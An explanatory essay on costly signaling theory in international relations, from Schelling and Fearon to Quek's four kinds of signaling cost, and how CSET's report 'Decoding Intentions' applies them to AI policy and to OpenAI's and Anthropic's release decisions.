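# Costly Signaling Theory and Its Application to AI in "Decoding Intentions"

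## Why a signal must cost something: Schelling, Jervis and Fearon

Costly signaling theory, developed in economics and political science, explains how one party can convince another of something the other cannot check. Words alone often fail, because a liar can say them as easily as an honest person. An action can still persuade if a liar would lose too much by taking it. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence published an early formal model of the idea, in which workers use education to show employers their ability. Scholars of international relations then used the theory to explain how states threaten, bargain and sometimes end up in wars that neither side wanted.

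*Decoding Intentions* is an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It adopts four kinds of signaling cost from a 2021 article by the political scientist Kai Quek. Two of the four come from James Fearon's 1997 work, which built on Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis.

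### What a state knows and cannot prove

A government usually knows better than other governments whether it would fight over a piece of territory. It could tell them, but it has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, since a rival who thinks it will fight is more likely to give way. A government planning an attack has a reason to sound harmless instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this combination of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it one of two main explanations of why states fight when both would be better off with a settlement.

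In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev distinguishes between a threat being credible, meaning that the sender would carry it out, and the opponent believing it. People often confuse the two. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the German border region that treaties required Germany to keep demilitarized. On Slantchev's account, Hitler was bluffing and would not have fought had France resisted. His threat was not credible, but the French believed it and let the troops stay. In 1939 Britain and France did mean to fight, but their commitment failed to prevent the war.

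In game theory, the sender's *type* is the hidden characteristic that the receiver wants to know. In the simplest version, a state is either resolved, meaning willing to fight over the matter in dispute, or unresolved. *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is sincere. If a bare declaration of resolve were enough to win a concession, both types would make it, and the receiver would learn nothing. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which all types send the same signal and none would gain by switching, given how the receiver responds. In a *separating equilibrium*, which is stable in the same sense, different types send different signals, so the receiver can work out the type. There are also mixed outcomes, in which unresolved types bluff some of the time and receivers call some of the bluffs.

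A signal's cost must be high enough to deter unreliable senders but low enough that reliable ones will still bear it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models a country that wants to join a body such as the World Trade Organization and an existing member that must decide whether to cooperate with the applicant. A reliable applicant gains a lot from cooperation, while an unreliable one gains less and will cheat. If the cost of entry is too low, unreliable applicants also join, at least sometimes, and membership is weak evidence of reliability. If it is too high, nobody joins.

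The cost must therefore deter some types more than others. Sometimes this is because the cost itself differs between types. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) gives the example of a ten-year car warranty, which is inexpensive for the maker of a good car but ruinous for the maker of a bad one. In other cases, including Fearon's model, both types bear the same cost, but one has more to gain from being believed.

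### Schelling on binding oneself

Schelling, an economist, came to the problem through nuclear strategy. In 1954 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how Schelling saw that carrying out such a threat would be suicidal once the Soviet Union could strike back. An enemy might reasonably conclude that the United States would sooner abandon its ally. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France.

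Schelling's solution, first set out in 1956 and developed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was for the sender to restrict its own freedom. If a state makes backing out impossible or very damaging to itself, it no longer has to persuade anyone that it is brave. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but Schelling thought the deaths of those soldiers would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. He also noticed that a leader who would never choose nuclear war can still threaten to raise the risk of one starting by accident.

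The same device can support a promise. Reiter mentions that the Greek city-states of the fifth century BCE exchanged hostages to back their peace agreements, because a city that broke the agreement would lose the people it had handed over. In both uses the sender changes what it will want to do later. This is different from showing what it wanted all along, though a single act can do both. Theorists took some time to distinguish the two.

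### Jervis and the puzzle of cheap signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis took the observer's point of view and divided the evidence that states have about one another into *signals* and *indices*. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on open or tacit convention, as when a government recalls its ambassador to show displeasure. A deceiver can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is evidence that observers believe to be tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions, and therefore hard to fake. An intercepted private message is an index if the people reading it think it was not meant for them to see. Observers can be wrong, since a state that learns which indices its rivals watch can try to doctor them.

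Slantchev reads Jervis's distinction between signals and indices as an early version of the distinction between cheap talk and costly signaling. Jervis's terms can mislead a modern reader, because his "signals" are cheap talk, and a "costly signal" in the later literature is closer to his "index".

Jervis's division left open why diplomats spend so much time sending and studying conventional signals if they are so easy to fake. His own answer was largely reputation, since a state that lies damages its ability to use these signals the next time, when it may be telling the truth. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) offers another answer. An explicit threat can be dangerous because it changes how other states see the sender's intentions. A state that threatens anyway shows that it cares enough about the issue to accept the danger, even though the words themselves cost nothing.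 In Trager's model, some resolved states keep quiet to avoid this danger, and war can follow because they never announced their resolve.

According to these answers, cheap talk can be informative when it has some consequence that is worse for insincere or half-hearted speakers. But it conveys less information the more the two sides' interests conflict, and rivals' interests usually conflict severely in a crisis.

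### Fearon's game, move by move

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) builds on these ideas by formally comparing two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader incurs a *sunk cost* when sending the signal and cannot recover it, whatever happens next. *Tying hands* creates a cost that the leader incurs later, and only if they break the commitment. Fearon's main example of such a cost is the *audience cost*, the political or reputational penalty that a leader suffers for publicly backing down.

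The game is played between a defender, who holds a prize such as territory, and a challenger, who may try to take it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), the preprint of Quek's 2021 article, restates the rules in an appendix. Each player privately learns how much the prize is worth to it. The defender then chooses a signal of size *m*, which can be zero. The challenger observes the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does not, the game ends and the defender keeps the prize. Otherwise, the defender must fight or back down. In a war, the defender wins with probability *p* and incurs a cost *c* whether it wins or loses.

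The two versions of the game differ only in where the defender pays *m*. With *v* for the value of the prize to the defender, its payoffs are these:

| Outcome | Sunk cost | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | *v* − *m* | *v* |
| Challenge, defender backs down | −*m* | −*m* |
| Challenge, defender fights | *pv* − *c* − *m* | *pv* − *c* |

At the last move, the defender chooses whether to fight or back down. Under sunk costs, it compares *pv* − *c* − *m* with −*m*. The *m* cancels, so the defender fights only if *v* is greater than *c*/*p*, as it would have done without a signal. Spending the money can therefore show the defender's resolve, but doesn't increase it. Under tied hands, the defender compares *pv* − *c* with −*m*, and fights if *v* is greater than (*c* − *m*)/*p*. The larger the penalty for backing down, the less the defender has to value the prize before it will fight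 for it.

The first of Fearon's two main results is that, in equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send a costly signal and then give in when challenged. With tied hands, a defender that is going to fight never incurs the penalty, so it can set the penalty as high as it likes. A defender that is going to back down might well incur it, so at some level the risk stops being worthwhile.

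Slantchev explains that with sunk costs, the game also has equilibria in which some defenders bluff, and that Fearon removes them with a rule called the Intuitive Criterion. Under this rule, a challenger who sees an unexpectedly costly signal rules out any type of defender that could not profit from sending it. Slantchev shows that some bluffing can still survive unless the most determined defenders value the prize highly enough. In the standard case, only one level of signal remains, and only resolved defenders send it. Because the challenger only needs to know whether the defender would fight, spending less would leave doubt and spending more would be wasteful.

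The second result is that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

### The game in numbers

In an invented example, the defender has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, war costs it 20, and the prize is worth 30 to a weak type and 50 to a strong type. Fighting is worth −5 to the weak type (half of 30, minus 20) and 5 to the strong type, while backing down is worth 0. Without a signal, the weak type gives in when challenged and the strong type fights.

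If the leader makes a public pledge that carries an audience cost of 10, backing down is worth −10 to the weak type. Fighting is still worth −5, so the weak type fights, and its threat is no longer a bluff.

A sunk cost of 10 has no such effect. After paying it, the weak type gets −10 from backing down and −15 from fighting, so it still backs down. The payment also proves nothing about the payer's type. If the challenger took a payment of 10 as a sign of strength, the weak type would make it, keep a prize worth 30 and come out 20 ahead.

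A sunk cost of 35 does separate the two types. The weak type would lose 5 even if the challenger believed the signal and yielded, so it prefers to stay silent. The strong type ends up with 15, more than the 5 it would get by staying silent and fighting when challenged. Any amount between 30 and 45 would also work, as long as the challenger always yields to a defender it believes to be strong.

Some challengers, however, will not yield because they too would rather fight than do without the prize. Suppose one challenger in five is like this, and weak and strong defenders are equally common. A strong defender who sinks 35 can now expect only 6 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 − 35), hardly more than it gets from silence. With the audience cost of 10, it can expect 41, because it never pays the penalty. The weak type can expect 23 rather than 0, but it now fights the determined challengers as well. War breaks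 out in 20 percent of cases under the audience cost and in 10 percent under the sunk cost, where only strong defenders fight. In this small example, both halves of Fearon's second result occur because tying hands makes some defenders fight who would otherwise have conceded.

### Mixed signals and mixed evidence

Fearon warned that the two mechanisms are ideal types and that there are, in words Quek quotes, "few examples of the pure case" of a sunk cost. Most military measures are not pure sunk costs, but Slantchev suggests one that may be, the nuclear missiles that the United States placed in Western Europe during the Cold War. They were expensive and would have made no difference to the outcome of an all-out nuclear exchange, so their main function may have been to show commitment.

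Mobilizing an army is the usual textbook example of a sunk cost, but Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that it also changes the state's incentive to fight. The state pays for the mobilization whatever happens, but the troops raise its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. With the invented figures, if the weak type spends 10 on troops and its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, fighting is worth −9 (0.7 × 30 − 20 − 10) and backing down is worth −10. The weak type therefore fights, whereas spending the same 10 as a pure sunk cost did not change its choice.

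When Slantchev combines both effects in one model, bluffing is possible in equilibrium, so Fearon's first result does not hold for what is probably the most common military signal. The link between resolve and war also changes. The 2004 draft of the article describes an outcome in which the danger of war is greatest with states that care moderately. These states mobilize and then attack, while states that care little do not mobilize and states that care most mobilize so heavily that the opponent gives up.

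Fearon's second result faces a different objection. If leaders do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, they should tie their hands whenever they can. Reiter argues that since 1945 they have mostly avoided doing so, and that they prefer sunk costs because these leave them free to stay out of what he calls "the wrong war". He finds that every alliance treaty of the period contains language loose enough to let a member stay out without violating it. The problem lies more in what Fearon's game leaves out than in his mathematics. His defender knows from the start what the prize is worth and what war would cost, and neither changes afterwards. A real leader signing a treaty knows neither for certain, so the option of backing out has a value that the game leaves out.

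Historians have also had difficulty finding evidence of audience costs. Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that the mechanism was crucial in any of them. Fearon's model does not predict many cases of the public punishing leaders for backing down, since a leader who has tied his hands does not back down. But the mechanism depends on the opponent noticing that the leader has made it hard for himself to back down, so if it were important, the opponent's records ought to show some trace of it.

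Experiments can avoid some limits of archival research because the experimenter decides who is resolved. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three experiments on sunk costs. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers did not give way as senders expected, and sinking costs does not help the sender unless the receiver responds.

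By contrast, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, presented a crisis scenario to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and to the Israeli public, and found that both kinds of signal affected how resolved people judged a leader to be. The two findings can be reconciled because the Israeli study measured what people thought of the sender, whereas Quek's experiments measured whether receivers yielded. A receiver can raise its estimate of the sender's resolve and still stand firm if the estimate began low or if the receiver values the prize highly. Fearon allowed for such failures in 1997, when he listed as an open puzzle why the reasoning that rules out bluffs in his model does not always do so in practice.

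## Quek's four kinds of signaling cost

Almost all later research on costly signaling between states relied on Fearon's two mechanisms, sunk costs and tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek asked whether there could be others. Fearon's two differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Quek treated these as two properties with two possible values each, which gives four combinations, two of which had no name.

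| | Cost does not depend on keeping one's word | Cost depends on keeping one's word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid when signaling** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An *installment cost* is one that the sender will pay in the future whether or not it keeps its word. A *reducible cost* is one that the sender pays when it sends the signal but can wholly or partly offset by keeping its word. States had been building foreign bases and bomb shelters for decades before Quek's work, and Quek does not claim to have found new behavior. Scholars had written about both but had treated their costs as sunk or as a form of tied hands.

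### Installment costs

Quek's main example is a nuclear base that the United States builds in another country to show that it would defend its host. The cost of building the base is sunk, while the cost of maintaining it, including security, specialists' pay and upkeep, is an installment cost. Quek estimates that a base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year to maintain, compared with $384 million in total for adding nuclear storage to existing air bases. The annual figure is rough, because it was calculated by dividing the projected cost of the whole American arsenal evenly among its warheads. Some installment costs are not financial, since each year the weapons stay abroad brings some risk of an accident or misuse.

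Quek's better argument against treating installment costs as sunk costs paid later is that delay and doubt can both make the total cost smaller than it looks. Quek also argues that a "future sunk cost" is a contradiction in terms, because a sunk cost is by definition already paid. This shows only that the phrase is awkward, since an economist could still add up the expected payments and treat the total as a single cost.

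In the previous section's invented example, the weak defender valued the prize at 30, so only a sunk cost above 30 would stop it from imitating a strong one. Suppose the signal instead costs 5 a year for ten years, or 50 in all. If the defender discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the payments are worth about 31 today, barely enough to deter it. If there is also a one-in-ten chance each year that a new government will stop paying, the expected cost falls to about 19. The weak defender would accept that cost for a prize worth 30, so the signal no longer separates the two types.

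The second problem is serious because a state that never meant to defend its ally has the least reason to keep paying, so the cost is lowest for the senders it is supposed to deter. Some installments avoid this problem because the sender cannot escape them, for instance when dismantling an installation would cost more than maintaining it. Where the sender can stop paying, Quek suggests that it may also need to tie its hands, so that stopping brings a separate penalty.

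Installment costs have an advantage over a single cost because they give the receiver new evidence each time the sender incurs one. Quek thinks this may matter most for general deterrence, where a state wants to discourage attack over many years, outside any particular crisis.

### Reducible costs

A government that builds bomb shelters for its civilians pays for them immediately. The shelters save lives if it later goes to war but bring no benefit if it backs down, so building them gives the government more reason to carry out its threat.

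Quek describes three ways in which keeping one's word can offset the original cost:

- **Prepayment.** A state buys weapons that it would need in a war anyway. The total bill is unchanged, but less of it remains to be paid when the decision to fight arrives. Quek compares this to threatening to move out after a quarrel with one's bags already packed.
- **A real reduction in the cost of war.** Shelters belong here, as does evacuating people who live near a disputed border. So does early mobilization, if mobilizing late would cost more and leave the army no stronger.
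- **Political vindication.** A leader who raises taxes for defense may lose support at first, but regain it if war comes and voters decide that the leader showed foresight.

Unlike mobilization in Slantchev's model, none of the three has to change the chance of winning. Political vindication is the least reliable because it depends on how voters will interpret a war that has not happened yet.

The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adapts Fearon's game to reducible costs. The defender again spends *m* on a signal, but recovers a share *δ* of it by fighting. Fighting is worth *pv* − *c* − *m* + *δm* and backing down is worth −*m*, so the defender fights if *v* is greater than (*c* − *δm*)/*p*. This is the condition for a sunk cost when *δ* is 0 and for tied hands when *δ* is 1. A fully recoverable cost therefore gives the defender the same incentive to fight as an audience cost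 of the same size.

The two mechanisms differ when the threat works and the challenger gives way. A leader who has tied his hands then bears no cost, but one who has built shelters has already paid for them and recovers the cost only if there is a war. In the earlier example, where one challenger in five would not yield, the strong defender could expect a payoff of 41 with an audience cost of 10. With a fully recoverable cost of 10, it can expect only 33, because it loses the 10 in the four cases out of five where the challenger yields. With either mechanism, the weak defender fights if challenged, so war breaks out in 20 percent of cases.

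Quek suggests that reducible costs may communicate resolve without raising the risk of war as much as military signals that tie hands. In this version of the game, that depends on how much the defender recovers. If it recovers less than half of the 10, the weak type goes back to conceding, and the extra risk of war disappears. Quek also acknowledges that the size of the trade-off varies between models.

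Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, collected the examples of sunk-cost signals in mainstream international relations research and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states would rather improve their chance of winning or make a down payment on the cost of war, which is the prepayment form of a reducible cost. This seems to conflict with Reiter's view that governments since 1945 have preferred sunk costs because these leave them free to stay out of a war. The disagreement may be partly about classification, since one scholar can count an arms purchase as a sunk cost and another as a down payment. The distinction matters because a down payment makes war more attractive to the state that has paid it, so governments that believed they were preserving their freedom to stay out of a war may have given up some of it.

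### Mixed signals and partial costs

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. President Kennedy's blockade of Cuba in October 1962 was immediately expensive, and it was a public commitment that would have been embarrassing to abandon. It also had installment costs, since Kennedy warned Americans to expect months of sacrifice. In the same speech, he announced that the families of personnel at the American base at Guantanamo had left. This was a reducible cost because it would have lowered the losses in a war.

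Quek uses such cases to address a puzzle that Jervis raised. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy started a civil defense program and planned fallout shelters, which Jervis considered cheap and of little military use. If these measures also made war less damaging to the United States, they could have been more persuasive than such cheap measures would normally be.

The historical evidence for this is thin. Just before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement of the Cuban crisis, he received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, which Quek counts as another reducible-cost signal. But he also learned that American forces had gone to their second-highest state of alert, and that a journalist had told Soviet agents an attack on Cuba was close. Nobody can tell from this how much the hospital report influenced his decision. The idea also risks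 explaining too much, because almost any preparation for war lowers the cost of war somewhat, so a scholar looking for a reducible cost after a successful threat will usually find one.

Four cells may not be enough, because some costs depend only partly on the sender's conduct. The share *δ* can take any value between 0 and 1, so costs can range continuously from sunk to fully reducible. Quek similarly accepts that installments a state might stop paying are "not completely non-contingent".

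These cases still fit the table if each part of a cost is sorted separately. A state that spends 10 and would recover 4 by keeping its word has a sunk cost of 6 and a fully reducible cost of 4. A state that will pay 3 next year if it keeps its word and 8 if it breaks it has an installment cost of 3 and a tied-hands cost of 5. Any cost that is at least as large for a sender who breaks its word as for one who keeps it can be divided this way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a paper on how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive lead in AI, calls the scheme "a logically valid decomposition" of the possible costly signals. The scheme leaves out costs that make a threat more expensive to carry out, which Quek sets aside in a footnote because they reduce credibility.

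Even a complete list of a signal's costs does not explain why the signal works, because the type of cost does not determine whether insincere senders are less willing to bear it. In Patell and Guest's model, an installment cost alone does not help observers distinguish a state with aggressive plans from a restrained one, because the aggressive state gains at least as much from being trusted and will bear just as high a cost.

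A signal can also be informative without being very costly. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) consider a state that commits itself to a signaling rule before it learns how much it will value the prize. The rule might require a military exercise only if the state turns out to be resolved. Since the state cannot depart from the rule, the exercise doesn't have to be costly enough to deter imitation, and the state chooses the least costly action that its opponent can recognize. If the state is likely enough to be resolved, the best rule is the reverse, so that an unresolved state holds the exercise and doing nothing signals resolve.

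The payment in this model is a sunk cost, but the earlier commitment makes it believable. That commitment is hard to uphold in practice because a state that finds it lacks resolve will want to break the rule. Sawada and colleagues propose preventing this with laws or automated systems, and cite American military alert levels as a partial precedent.

### Four experiments

Quek tested how people judge the four kinds of cost in online experiments on 5 and 6 December 2017. The participants were 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then saw one kind of cost at one of three levels (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly). About 140 people saw each version. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat,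 from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

The table gives the average ratings. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference between costs of 0 and 10 at least as large as the one observed if the cost had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 | *p* |
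|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 | < 0.001 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 | 0.035 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 | 0.147 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 | < 0.001 |

Only reducible costs improved credibility at the low level. For the other three kinds, average credibility was slightly lower with a cost of 2 than with no cost, although none of these drops was significant. Quek connects this to Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Participants could see from the scale that X might have spent much more.

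The abstract of *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* states that each mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high. The data do not support this well for installment costs. A cost of 10 did not differ significantly from no cost, so the claim rests on the comparison between costs of 10 and 2 (*p* = 0.040). Quek made three comparisons in each experiment, and a standard correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, which this result would miss. Tied hands would meet that threshold, but only on the comparison between 10 and 2 (*p* = 0.001). The data do not show that installment costs fail, either, because their gain of 0.35 is not much smaller than the 0.46 for tied hands. Quek's discussion is more careful than the abstract and describes the effect of installment costs as "more subdued".

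A larger problem is that the average rating for a threat with a cost of 0 ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, even though the threat was the same in each. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide between randomly assigned groups, so the wording must have mattered. Participants in the reducible-cost group read that X "has paid a cost of 0" and would get back 0, which may have drawn attention to how little X had risked. The gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments.

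For this reason, one cannot rank the four mechanisms by their scores. Ratings for reducible costs rose most steeply, but they started lowest and finished almost level with those for tied hands. A reducible cost of 2 received a lower average rating than a tied-hands threat that cost nothing. Quek points out that 54 percent of participants in the sunk-cost experiment found the costless threat credible, close to the 51 and 56 percent who gave way to such threats in the two groups Quek studied in 2016. That agreement is less impressive because the rating of a costless threat depended heavily on its wording.

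The wording may also explain some of the difference between reducible costs and tied hands. In the experiments, X recovered the whole reducible cost by fighting. If Z stayed put, X would end up with a net signaling cost of 0 by fighting and 10 by backing down, the same as under tied hands. But participants might have drawn a different conclusion because X had already paid. Quek suggests that, since people often take risks to recover a loss, participants may have expected X to do the same.

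The participants were members of the public judging threats between unnamed countries. The Knesset results of Yarhi-Milo and colleagues suggest this may matter less than it seems for the two older mechanisms, but their experiment did not include the two new ones. Quek also told participants how large the cost was and whether X could recover it, which a government receiving a real signal has to work out for itself.

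## How "Decoding Intentions" applied the four kinds to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) extended Quek's four kinds of cost from threats between states to AI, where many senders are companies and many messages are promises to be careful.

*Decoding Intentions* applies this theory to AI partly because private companies lead much of the innovation in the field, and a company's motives may diverge from those of its home government. A foreign government can therefore learn only so much about a company's plans from official policy. AI also has both civilian and military uses. As states and companies compete to deploy more capable systems, one side could misread another and escalate a conflict unintentionally. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals when trust is low, but warns that they work differently today than in the Cold War. After the Cuban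 crisis, a hotline let Washington send messages directly to Moscow. Today, by contrast, many more governments and companies send signals, which leaves more room for misunderstanding.

### Looser definitions

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price "if they back down" or otherwise fail to keep a promise or carry out a threat. Read literally, this definition covers only tied hands, although a sender that backs down also loses the chance to recover a reducible cost.

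*Decoding Intentions* also defines two of the types more loosely than Quek does. It describes installment costs as commitments that the sender will pay for in the future instead of the present. That description also fits tied hands, and it omits Quek's condition that the sender pays regardless of what it does. The report describes reducible costs as costs that the sender can offset "depending on the actions of the signaler". In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the sender can offset them only by fulfilling the threat or promise. Several of the AI examples fit the report's wording but not Quek's.

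### The examples

Imbrie and colleagues give examples of each of the four kinds for military AI, for "democratic AI" (AI that respects human rights, civil liberties and privacy) and for companies.

| | Military AI | Democratic AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Promise to keep a human involved in nuclear command decisions | Commit in advance to specific responses to AI-enabled attacks on democratic societies | Disclose models' training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
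| **Sunk costs** | Pay for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail); explore emblems that identify AI-enabled weapons | Publish guidance for companies in markets where misuse is likely | Invest in trusted hosting services and testing facilities |
| **Installment costs** | Commit to lasting verification and detailed accounting of computing power | Develop common standards and tools for AI auditors | Commit to real-time monitoring of incidents and common standards for incident data |
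| **Reducible costs** | Require and reward investment in interpretable models and alternative designs | Sponsor prizes for safety research and privacy technology | Publish impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

The promise about nuclear command is a clear case of tied hands. The emblems are less clearly a sunk cost, since painting a symbol on a weapon is inexpensive. They work more like tied hands, because an emblem would mainly make it easier to trace an attack to the state responsible, which would then face greater consequences if it later misused the weapon.

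In other examples, the sender gives up very little. "Decoding Intentions" lists licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as a sunk cost, but a government that imposes them passes most of the expense to companies. Paying doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because both have to comply. Guidance for companies in risky markets has a similar weakness, unless publishing it hurts the government politically.

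Verification and compute accounting, which tracks the use of AI chips, matter more because they would give a rival direct evidence of conduct than because of their expense. Such evidence is closer to what Jervis called an index. Both measures would also strengthen tied hands, because others can punish a broken promise only if they find out about it.

"Decoding Intentions" includes investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, among its examples of reducible costs. The investment could pay a developer back by helping its engineers find faults or by winning over cautious customers. But the developer would get those benefits whether or not it kept a promise about safety. If it spends 10 and later gains 6 from easier debugging, its sunk cost is in effect 4, and the signal is cheaper for insincere developers too.

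The investment becomes a reducible cost if the developer also promises to release only models that it can inspect. The research lets the developer keep that promise without holding products back, much as bomb shelters let a government carry out a threat of war at a lower cost. Prizes for safety research need a similar promise to fit Quek's definition of a reducible cost. Published audits come closer to fitting it without such a promise, because a company that reveals its faults is embarrassed immediately and can recover some of its reputation by correcting them.

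### Two government cases

One of the three case studies in "Decoding Intentions" examines how major powers signal about military AI and autonomous weapons. Revealing a capability can make a message more believable, but it may also expose secrets. The most relevant lesson is that governments must decide how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it at all. The signal can still fail if the officials who receive it lack the context to judge it.

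In its case study on the United States government and democratic AI, "Decoding Intentions" considers American support for democratic AI principles a powerful message, but one that could cause a breach with partners who do not share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. It calls such signals "inadvertently costly". In Quek's terms, the risk of hypocrisy is a tied-hands cost because it depends on the government violating its own principles. Friction with partners is closer to an installment cost, since it can arise even if the government lives up to them. Neither is much evidence of American resolve unless officials foresaw the cost and accepted it, because an unexpected cost shows a mistake rather than a willingness to bear it.

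CSET recommends that policymakers make signals part of a wider strategy, coordinate them with companies, and practice sending and reading them in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors. An exercise could reveal that one government underestimates the cost of another's signal, a problem Quek's experiments avoided by stating each cost. But a competitor has some reason to hide which signals it finds persuasive.

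### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

The study of companies compares two decisions about language models. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a *system card*, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers interested in those risks received the card well. But Imbrie and colleagues judged it a weak signal of OpenAI's broader commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

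OpenAI intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview". The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older model that many customers already used, so OpenAI presumably saw no need for equally detailed safety testing. ChatGPT's success alarmed other technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. OpenAI also faced criticism over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labeled its data, and how easily users could bypass the chatbot's safeguards. "Decoding Intentions" concludes that actions a company never meant as signals can drown out the signals it sends deliberately.

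The conclusion is reasonable, but the launch is stronger evidence of ChatGPT's effects than of OpenAI's intentions. If the company did not expect a rush among its competitors, launching the chatbot did not show that it was willing to start one. Its conduct after the rush began, including publishing the GPT-4 system card, is better evidence of its intentions because by then it knew what a release could do.

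"Decoding Intentions" contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The paper argues that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible because the company accepted a possible loss of revenue. It classifies the loss as an installment cost, which it defines in this passage as "fixed costs that cannot be offset over time". According to the paper, Anthropic wanted to promote responsible norms in the industry, not to recover the money through a larger market share.

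Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the report seemed to criticize OpenAI while praising its biggest rival, according to an email the New York Times saw in 2023. Toner, then on OpenAI's board, defended the report as an academic paper.

Whether the lost revenue was an installment cost depends on when Anthropic sent the signal. Quek notes that when a government announces a foreign base, the cost is an installment because it is still to come, while the construction itself is a sunk cost. When Anthropic decided to wait, its losses were similarly still to come. By the time CSET published its report, Claude was on sale and the losses were in the past, so to readers they were a sunk cost. The phrase in "Decoding Intentions" about costs that cannot be offset applies equally to both kinds of cost.

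It is harder to say whether the cost depended on Anthropic's conduct, because the answer depends on what Anthropic was promising. If the promise was to wait, Anthropic lost revenue for as long as it kept the promise and could have stopped the loss by releasing Claude. Quek's four types don't include a cost that comes only from keeping a promise. If the delay supported a broader promise, such as putting safety before speed in later decisions, the lost revenue does fit the scheme, because Anthropic cannot recover it whether or not it keeps that promise.

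Few outsiders could have noticed at the time that Anthropic was withholding Claude, because most of the public did not know the model existed. People at other laboratories may have heard about it, but the public learned of the delay afterwards, largely from Anthropic. A company can describe its own past restraint at almost no cost, although former employees or early testers might contradict a false account.

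The delay may also have seemed less costly in 2022 than it did a year later. Nobody yet knew how popular chatbots would be, and OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. The relevant cost is what Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait, which may have been much less than what it actually lost.

A company that cares little about safety can also have reasons to delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model how competition affects the timing of AI releases. When moving first brings an advantage, companies may release too early. But they may also delay to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk themselves. Anthropic waited for someone else to release a comparable chatbot, which is consistent with both that motive and concern for safety.

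### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic made a more explicit promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. This tied its hands, since breaking the pledge would have damaged its reputation. The Next Web reported that Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026 and promised only to match its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

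Anthropic was criticized for the revision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The harm from the criticism is difficult to measure, but the episode shows a limit on this kind of pledge. If a company would lose 10 units by breaking a promise and 3 by rewriting it, a company that wants to escape will rewrite it, so the promise ties its hands by only 3.

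Vague terms lower the cost further. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found no clear account of how Anthropic would decide to stop scaling up its models. Outsiders cannot easily tell that a company has broken a rule if they do not know what triggers the rule. Reiter found that alliance treaties leave states similar room to escape their commitments.

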